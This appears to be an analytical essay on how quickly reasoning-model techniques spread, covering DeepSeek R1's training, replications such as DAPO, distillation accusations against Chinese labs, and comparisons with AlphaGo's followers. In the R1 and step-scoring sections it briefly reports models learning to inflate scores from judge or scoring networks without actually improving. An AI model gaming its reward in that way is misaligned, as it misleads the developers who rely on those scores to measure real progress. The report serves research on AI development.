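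R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and a total of 512 answers. It produced about 5.3 million answers in all, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Its written reasoning grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had learned to check its work and try other approaches because doing so led to more right answers.

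### Turning R1-Zero into a usable product

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek produced R1 through four more stages. In the table, AlpacaEval tests how well a model responds to general requests.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base with automatic rewards | 77.9% | 24.7% |
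| R1 Dev1 | Trained V3-Base on thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Trained V3-Base on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Added more reinforcement learning, partly with neural networks as judges | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra stages improved the AIME score by less than two points, but they made R1 a far better assistant. This fits the sceptics' claim that a clear win signal makes an ability easier to copy. One automatic reward was enough for contest maths, while general helpfulness took curated examples and trained judge models. DeepSeek used the judge models for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that with longer use the model learned to raise its scores from them without getting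 better.

### Tree search, step scoring and the cost of R1

DeepSeek had tried the two more complicated methods that outsiders expected. It describes both attempts as unsuccessful in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its paper, but says the ideas might still work for someone else.

DeepSeek modelled its tree search on AlphaGo. The model divided its answers into steps, and a value network guided the search. Because the model had far too many possible continuations to search, the researchers limited how many it could explore from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a value network accurate enough for the model to keep improving round after round, the way AlphaGo Zero did.

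Step scoring failed for other reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and an intermediate step is hard to check. People could not label enough steps by hand, and the model could exploit a network that did the scoring.

Moonshot reached the same conclusion separately. It trained Kimi k1.5 without tree search, a value network or step scoring. The model came out on the same day as R1, according to a later review by the blogger morluto. OpenAI's secrecy may have led its competitors to lose some time on approaches that did not work. But if two companies found a workable method independently within 130 days, the secret was not very hard to guess. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 used the same method or a more complicated one.

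The final training was cheap by the standards of frontier models:

| Stage | Nvidia H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out V3's training, which cost about $5.6 million at the same rental price, and the earlier experiments, including some on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The total is between KataGo's $37,000 and ELF OpenGo's $1.9 million. Each of R1-Zero's answers cost about four cents, compared with about one cent for a KataGo training game.

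With 512 chips, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in just over eight days and R1 in between three and four. It could therefore have spent most of the 130 days working out what to do, and it may have started before o1-preview came out. The supplement describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, which DeepSeek chose because the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. DeepSeek's wording could mean that it ran this experiment before o1-preview's release. If so, R1 was partly an independent discovery, and the work took longer than 130 days.

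### Repeating DeepSeek's work

DeepSeek released R1's weights and the code for running the model, but not the code or the full data for training it. Other groups soon tried to recreate the missing code and data, at very different scales.

TinyZero, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared within a week. It applied R1-Zero's method to a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with three billion parameters learned to check its work and try alternatives, for less than $30 of computing. The experiment reproduced the emergence of such behaviour, but only on one easy task, so the model did not become a good general reasoner.

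Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began its Open-R1 project in the same month to rebuild all the missing data and code in public. The project planned to start with training examples written by R1, so its early work copied R1's outputs and did not repeat the reinforcement learning.

Alibaba released the full QwQ-32B in March. The company said that the model, which has 32 billion parameters, performed about as well as R1, which has 671 billion (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). QwQ-32B needs much less memory than R1 but almost as much arithmetic, because R1 is a sparse model. Alibaba had released its first QwQ model before DeepSeek published anything about R1's training, so the 44 days between R1 and QwQ-32B do not show how long it takes to copy the method from DeepSeek's paper.

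*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a better test because they set out to repeat a specific experiment. DeepSeek had also applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and reached 47% on AIME. With plain GRPO on the same model, the researchers reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and noted that other groups had had similar trouble.

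They then added improvements one at a time:

- Ignoring answers that the length limit had cut off, instead of punishing them, raised the score to 36%.
- Letting unlikely words gain probability faster raised it to 38%. With the usual limit, a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2% in one update, so the model soon stops exploring.
- Penalising overlong answers gradually raised it to 41%, and giving every token equal weight raised it to 42%.
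- Replacing questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, which teach the model nothing, raised it to 50%.

The final version beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Both teams used 512 answers per step, so the final version learned from about half as many answers, although it also had to generate many others that it discarded. The researchers published their code and 17,000 problems 56 days after R1's release, so others no longer had to guess the missing details.

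R1 also influenced research that didn't copy it directly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), AI researcher Huan Sun called the model "quite influential" and suggested that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it.

### Reasoning training compared with Go

| | Go | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
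| First to publish a simple recipe | The leader, DeepMind | A follower, DeepSeek |
| Reward | A won or lost game | A right or wrong answer, or the results of software tests |
| Tree search in training | Yes | No |
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Practice | 4.9 million games (AlphaGo Zero, three-day run) | About 5.3 million answers (R1-Zero) |
| Time from first success to a strong follower | About 1 year or 22 months (Fine Art) | 130 days (R1) |
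| Time from published recipe to a strong copy | 6.5 months (ELF OpenGo) | 56 days (*DAPO*) |
| Later saving | About 50-fold in computing (KataGo) | About twofold in training steps (*DAPO*) |

In both episodes, the successful method was simpler than what came before, an automatic reward replaced human examples, and outsiders soon improved on the published version. Neither copy matched the largest original. Facebook aimed for the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, and *DAPO* repeated DeepSeek's experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model without trying to match R1.

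KataGo's saving was much larger than *DAPO*'s, but Wu published it more than a year after the AlphaGo Zero paper, whereas *DAPO* came out eight weeks after DeepSeek-R1. Leela Zero also took more than a year to reach top strength, because its volunteers had to generate millions of games with a network that began by playing at random. Alibaba and ByteDance could start from models already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

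Reasoning training spread faster than superhuman Go on both measures of time, even though OpenAI kept its method secret. This counts against the sceptic's argument that six and a half months is the shortest lag to expect. The sceptic can reply that the followers had already done most of the work during years of learning to build large pretrained models, and that the 130 days cover only the last step.

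### The need for a strong base model

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero wins to learn from even when it played at random, but a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward for solving a maths problem.

Some pretrained models are too weak to benefit from reasoning training. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models mostly repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved despite its small size, probably because Alibaba had trained it heavily on mathematics.

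The base model is also the expensive part. DeepSeek spent about 19 times as much on V3's final training run as on R1's. Most of the groups that repeated its work avoided this cost by using Alibaba's open-weight models. The quick spread of reasoning training therefore depended on the earlier spread of base models, and a developer without one would have needed much more time and money.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

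Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using abilities it already has. They often test this by giving a model k attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually look incapable if it gets only one, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

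Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

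Lucky guesses could produce this result, so Yue and colleagues checked the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems its base can already solve, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They contrasted this with Go, where reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. They also found that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns that its base lacked.

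GRPO's formula helps explain why. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will all be wrong about 98% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from the group. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem in five models of seven or eight billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

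Cai and colleagues show that a model can gain abilities its base model lacks, but their models had help from a teacher. Their result for ordinary reinforcement learning agrees with Yue and colleagues'. Both teams worked with fairly small models, so neither could rule out that the leading companies' much longer training runs add new abilities. Some research Cai and colleagues cite found that longer, carefully controlled training does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

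DeepSeek's own account is closer to the view that reasoning training brings out abilities the model already has. It wrote that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it. V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already generate plausible solutions for the reasoning training to select from.

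Reasoning training helps users whether it brings out abilities the base model already has or adds new ones, because a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless something else can pick out the right answer. The distinction matters more for proliferation. If training mainly brings out existing abilities, anyone with a strong open base model can cheaply copy a leader's reasoning model, and a lead has to come from pretraining. If longer training adds new abilities, a company that can afford millions of expensive attempts could pull ahead of others with an equally good base model.

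### Agents and other later advances

R1 was initially weak at software engineering. It scored only seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 40 points higher on AIME. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking each attempt took too long. Since then, much of the leading labs' progress has been in long, multi-step agent tasks of this kind.

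By broad public measures, these later advances have spread about as fast as reasoning did. Raschka's list includes three open models from 2026. Two had shorter lags at release than R1, and the third, Amazon's Ergo, had a longer one. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, open models took less time to match the first leading agent models than they had taken to match o1-preview.

These figures compare overall scores, and a follower may reach the same score with a different method. Outsiders knew the central idea behind o1 and could test whether they had reproduced it. The leading companies have disclosed much less about how they train agents, so nobody can date the spread of a particular technique in the same way. The lags are also longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's long simulated attacks than on AISI's short tasks, which, like R1's maths problems,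 are quick to attempt and easy to check.

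## Learning from the leader's outputs

AlphaGo's followers could hardly use the shortcut of training on its outputs. The 50 self-play games that DeepMind released can give human players new ideas, but they are far too few to train a strong neural network. They contain only about 10,000 moves, while KataGo's main run produced 241 million training examples.

Developers can collect far more output through a language model's public interface, and American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on huge amounts of it. If they are right, imitation may partly explain the short lags of 2026.

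### How Leela Zero learned from ELF OpenGo

AlphaGo's followers did learn from one another. Once Facebook had published the weights of ELF OpenGo, which was stronger than Leela Zero, the Leela Zero volunteers could run its network in their own software, have it play new games against itself, and add those games to their training data. This was more useful than a fixed collection of games because the volunteers could generate as many as their computers allowed.

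Wu thinks these games probably helped Leela Zero learn faster. He did not estimate how much faster, and their effect is hard to separate from that of Leela Zero's own self-play.

Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo, whose outputs Leela Zero had learned from. But Leela Zero had other advantages too, as its final network had 40 blocks, twice as many as ELF OpenGo's, and it trained for years instead of two weeks.

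KataGo used no outside games and still beat ELF OpenGo's final network. Wu estimated that it learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, though his paper does not report a win over Leela Zero's last networks. So although imitation was a useful shortcut in Go, a developer with better training methods could do without it.

### What distillation transfers

To distil a language model, a developer collects prompts, has a stronger "teacher" model respond to them, and trains a "student" model to produce the same responses. The student can learn from the teacher's final answers, written reasoning, or output probabilities.

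Final answers show the student what a good response looks like, including its format, tone and facts, but not how the teacher reached it. Reasoning traces also show the working, such as which approaches the teacher tried and how it checked them. The working for a hard maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns from each token.

Output probabilities contain the most information. A teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before it writes one. Suppose it is completing the sentence "Take the tablets" and gives "twice" 60%, "once" 30% and "with" 10%. A student that sees only the finished text learns from one of these words. A student that sees the probabilities learns from all three at once, by reducing

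L = − Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x)

where the sum covers every possible next token x. The second term of AlphaGo Zero's training objective has the same form, with the search as the teacher. AlphaGo Zero was in effect distilling its own search into its network.

Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" originally meant this matching of probabilities. Companies' public interfaces don't provide enough information to do that, so a rival without the weights has to learn from the text the model produces.

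Much distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and that academics often use distillation in their research. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs, but the makers of open models often allow it. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, whose Western developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi models, much as Leela Zero learned from ELF OpenGo.

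### Early imitators learned style more than knowledge

In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and responses, then trained a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on them to create Alpaca. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* why such comparisons could mislead. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised, but they barely improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, and sometimes got worse.

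Adding more imitation data of this general kind helped little, while using a larger base model helped a lot. Imitation did improve narrow skills that the data covered closely, such as answering one type of trivia question. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

### Reasoning traces taught more

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, and trained another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone.

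| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | From R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | From R1's outputs | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
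| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | From R1's outputs | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | From R1's outputs | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

With the same base model, distillation scored almost 26 points higher on AIME than reinforcement learning. Even the distilled model with 14 billion parameters outscored the larger model trained with reinforcement learning. *DAPO* later improved the reinforcement learning method, but this raised the larger model's score only to 50%.

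Every student scored below R1, and the smallest scored far below it. The 32-billion-parameter student trailed R1 by more on the science questions than on either maths test. The science questions depend more on knowledge, so the larger gap is consistent with the 2023 finding that imitation transfers facts poorly.

A student model may need very few examples. s1, another project from early 2025, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%. Part of the gain came from making the model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Sky-T1, a similar project at Berkeley, cost about $450 and used 17,000 answers, mostly from Alibaba's QwQ. Its model scored 43% on AIME, compared with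 50% for QwQ.

These prices leave out the teacher and the base model. s1 was trained on only a thousand examples, so it must have relied heavily on the mathematics Qwen had already learned.

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares two ways to further train an eight-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Training the model to write its own answers and match the teacher's probabilities for each token raised the score from 55% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the computing. But a developer can use the second method only with access to the teacher's probabilities, which Alibaba had because the teacher was its own model.

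### Accusations against Chinese developers

The best-known early accusation concerned R1. Quanta Magazine reported that unnamed sources had accused DeepSeek of distilling o1 without permission, and Just Security reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had spoken of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3-Base could have learned from those models indirectly, because its training data came from the web and included text the models had generated.

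In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

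Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger counts. They cover different periods, so the daily averages below are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
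| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime but gave no new counts for them. It alleged that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Some exchanges did not give a student model an answer to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and several labs had Claude grade other models' answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. These uses can speed up a follower's work, but they are more like hiring a skilled assistant than distillation.

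The three labs accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

The American government had made its own accusations by then. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the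 FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The U.S. government has fewer ways to stop distillation than to stop chip sales. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that current export controls don't cover distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to fight it would worry China's AI labs. Lambert thought that restricting distillation completely was almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would be much more effective.

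### How much of the lag does distillation explain?

Nobody has measured how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gave no figure and has a commercial interest in the answer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has said that the question lacks good analysis.

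Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to giving an estimate. It examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them, and tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but probably does not close it. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training and may explain only some of that reduction. Another is that people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time over GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI probably distilled from it.

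By the formula applied earlier to Aschenbrenner's forecast, if distillation makes a follower's computing go s times as far, it shortens the lag by

log₁₀(s) / g

years, where g is again the follower's yearly gain in orders of magnitude. At g = 1, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 12 months. If "several times" means three to five, distillation shortens the lag by about six to eight months, leaving four to six.

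That is close to many of the lags measured in 2026, but the match could be a coincidence. The calculation uses growth rates from 2024 and leaves out everything else that helps followers, such as knowing which methods work. If that help also reduces the computing they need, distillation must explain less of the difference, or followers' disadvantage must be larger than tenfold.

Lambert thought distillation mattered less. He did not consider it crucial to the abilities that Chinese labs add after pretraining, and he did not think its effect on the lag would be easy to measure. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

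The September counts weaken that part of his argument, because DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times as many. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But quantity stops being the main constraint well below that amount. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and Anthropic found in its own research that a model could make large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected.

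The labs with the most exchanges with Claude did not build the best open models. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot in Anthropic's February count, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open model that April. Alibaba had more than six times as many as Moonshot between May and July, but Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open models in November. These counts cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, so they can't rule out a large effect, but they suggest that how a lab uses the data matters more than how much it has.

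The accusation about Kimi K3 is also hard to convert into an estimate, in months, of how fast capabilities spread. Moonshot had launched K3 by 22 July, so some of the exchanges counted through the end of July came too late to help it. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns aimed mainly at its Opus models, not at Fable, its strongest public model.

If distillation became impossible, Chinese labs might replace some of what they lost. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, and that labs prefer to use models because models are much cheaper and less trouble. Labs could also learn from other open models. On this view, stopping distillation would matter less than you would expect from the amount of distilled data.

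Anthropic's new safeguards may provide better evidence. In October, Anthropic reported early results in which the safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation explains much of the short lag, Chinese models trained mostly after that date should fall further behind, unless their developers find other models to distill. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot released its weights in November, but Moonshot could have collected much of the model's training data before the safeguards took effect.

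Distillation also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the abilities Chinese labs get from their own computing, talent and data from those they get from the United States, including through distillation and smuggled chips. If American models stopped improving, a Chinese lab that relied mainly on distillation would have nothing new to copy, but one that relied mainly on its own research could keep improving and take the lead.

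### Can an imitator overtake its teacher?

A common argument is that distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but never past it. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher, and the leader will have improved by the time the student is ready. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, but a follower still needs time to train on what it collects. If training takes three months, OpenAI and Anthropic will have released one or two more models before the student is finished, assuming they keep to their pace in the agent era.

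The April White House memo added that distilled models do not match the original's full performance, though they may appear to on some benchmarks. This could help explain why open models trail by less on public tests than on private ones. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memo's claim no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

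A student can also beat its teacher if the developer selects the data well. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 30% of the time. If the developer collects eight answers to each and a program discards the wrong ones, it will have a correct solution to about

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

of the problems. A student that learns general methods from these solutions could be right more often on its first attempt than the teacher was. Lambert gives a real example from within one company. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, partly, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

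Leela Zero is a better test of the argument than KataGo, because Leela Zero imitated ELF OpenGo before passing it, while KataGo overtook it without imitation. The first AlphaGo also started from human moves and went beyond them through self-play. Imitation did not hold back Leela Zero or AlphaGo, because each also had new experience to learn from and an automatic way to tell a win from a loss.

The nearest equivalent for a language model is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The Zyphra researcher argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the reinforcement learning that follows produces the large gains in ability. Lambert notes that most of the computing for this training goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. A follower can therefore use distillation to get close to the leader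 with little computing, but it needs a lot of its own computing to get ahead, and Chinese labs have less of that than their American rivals.

Leela Zero also had an easier target, because ELF OpenGo's network stopped improving when Facebook finished training it, while Anthropic keeps replacing the versions of Claude that Chinese labs learn from.

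## Published methods, secrecy and a leader that keeps improving

DeepMind helped everyone trying to match AlphaGo by withdrawing the program from competition in May 2017 and publishing the method behind a stronger successor that October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their language models, and keep improving them.

### What DeepMind disclosed

The AlphaGo Zero paper in *Nature* gave other developers nearly everything needed to write their own program. Silver and colleagues described the network layer by layer and gave the number of simulations per move, the random noise added to the search and the size of each training batch (2,048 positions, drawn from the latest 500,000 games). They also explained that a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it took over generating self-play games.

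DeepMind did not release its code or trained networks, and its papers left out a few settings. One was the constant that multiplies the search's bonus for promising or little-tried moves. If it is too small, the search rarely tries moves that the network underrates, and if it is too large, the search wastes simulations on bad moves. Tian and colleagues at Facebook set it to 1.5. They also had to choose how many machines to use for self-play, and write software that kept 2,000 GPUs playing and sent the games to the machines training the network.

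Without DeepMind's weights, followers had no reference program to test against. If their program played badly, they couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a bug, a wrong setting or too little training. The missing pieces delayed Facebook somewhat, but it finished the whole project, including building and training the program, within about six and a half months of the paper.

Hiding the whole method would probably have delayed followers longer. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities guessed that another developer would have needed about six extra months without the published papers. DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 on maths without OpenAI's method, while *DAPO* repeated one of DeepSeek's experiments from a published description in 56 days. The two tasks were too different for the 74-day gap to be a reliable measure of the delay, but together with the GPT-3 guess it suggests that secrecy about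 a method delays a well-funded follower by roughly two to six months.

### A target that stopped moving

While DeepMind was still competing, its programs improved quickly. Silver and colleagues rate the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739 Elo points, and AlphaGo Master, which beat professionals online in January 2017, at 4,858. If a follower had spent those ten months building a perfect copy of the program that beat Lee, the copy would have won about one game in 630 against Master.

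The final AlphaGo Zero was another 327 points stronger. After AlphaZero in December 2017, the target barely moved.

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the leader and improves at the same rate. The gap stays at 12 months while both keep improving, but if the leader stops, the follower catches up after 12 months and is 12 months ahead after 24. Something like the second case happened in Go. KataGo's developers were still producing stronger networks in 2023, six years after AlphaGo Zero. KataGo has very probably surpassed DeepMind's last Go programs, though no match can confirm it.

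The lull after GPT-4 similarly shortened the lag for language models, by more than a year in the case of Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models much more often, so followers no longer benefit from such a lull.

### From open research to closed models

DeepMind's partial disclosure already departed from custom. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, explains that AI researchers expected one another to publish both a paper and the software behind it. Other scientists could then check the results and build on them. Once a paper was out, nobody owned the ideas in it.

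OpenAI moved further from this custom with GPT-2 in 2019. It released small versions of the model before more capable ones because it was concerned about misuse. Delaying a release does not stop others from trying to copy the work, as when an undergraduate tried to reproduce GPT-2 before the largest version was out. OpenAI later withheld GPT-3's weights and then most details of GPT-4's training.

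Epoch AI's data on leading models shows how little outsiders now know about them. It includes training compute estimates for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴ operations) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴). Its only figure for GPT-5 is marked "speculative", and it has none for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 or any Claude Opus model. Some open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, also lack estimates.

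Releasing a model's weights also reveals less than publishing the method used to train it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes in *Two Loops* (2026) that most of the models it calls open come with their weights but not their training data or code. Even DeepSeek's long description of R1's training left gaps that others had to fill.

Some secrecy has motives other than competition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid o1's raw reasoning mainly so that it could keep monitoring that reasoning, and only secondarily to prevent distillation. Hiding the reasoning still withheld the most useful material for imitation.

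### Models that stay inside the company

The lags measured between public models leave out those that leading companies use themselves and do not release.

Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in August 2026. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic wrote, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. The hidden lead seems to have been modest at that point. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a smaller advance than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

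By November the difference may have been larger. Mills (2026) reported in an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article's more than two dozen sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But in one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

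A small example shows how holding a model back changes the lag:

| Event | Month |
|---|---|
| The leader finishes training a model | January |
| The leader releases it | May |
| The follower finishes an equally good model | August |
| The follower releases it | September |

The public lag is four months, from May to September, but the follower reached this level in August, seven months after the leader did in January. Suppose the leader then finished a better model in June and kept it for its own use. In September the follower would appear to have caught up, because the best public models would be equally good.

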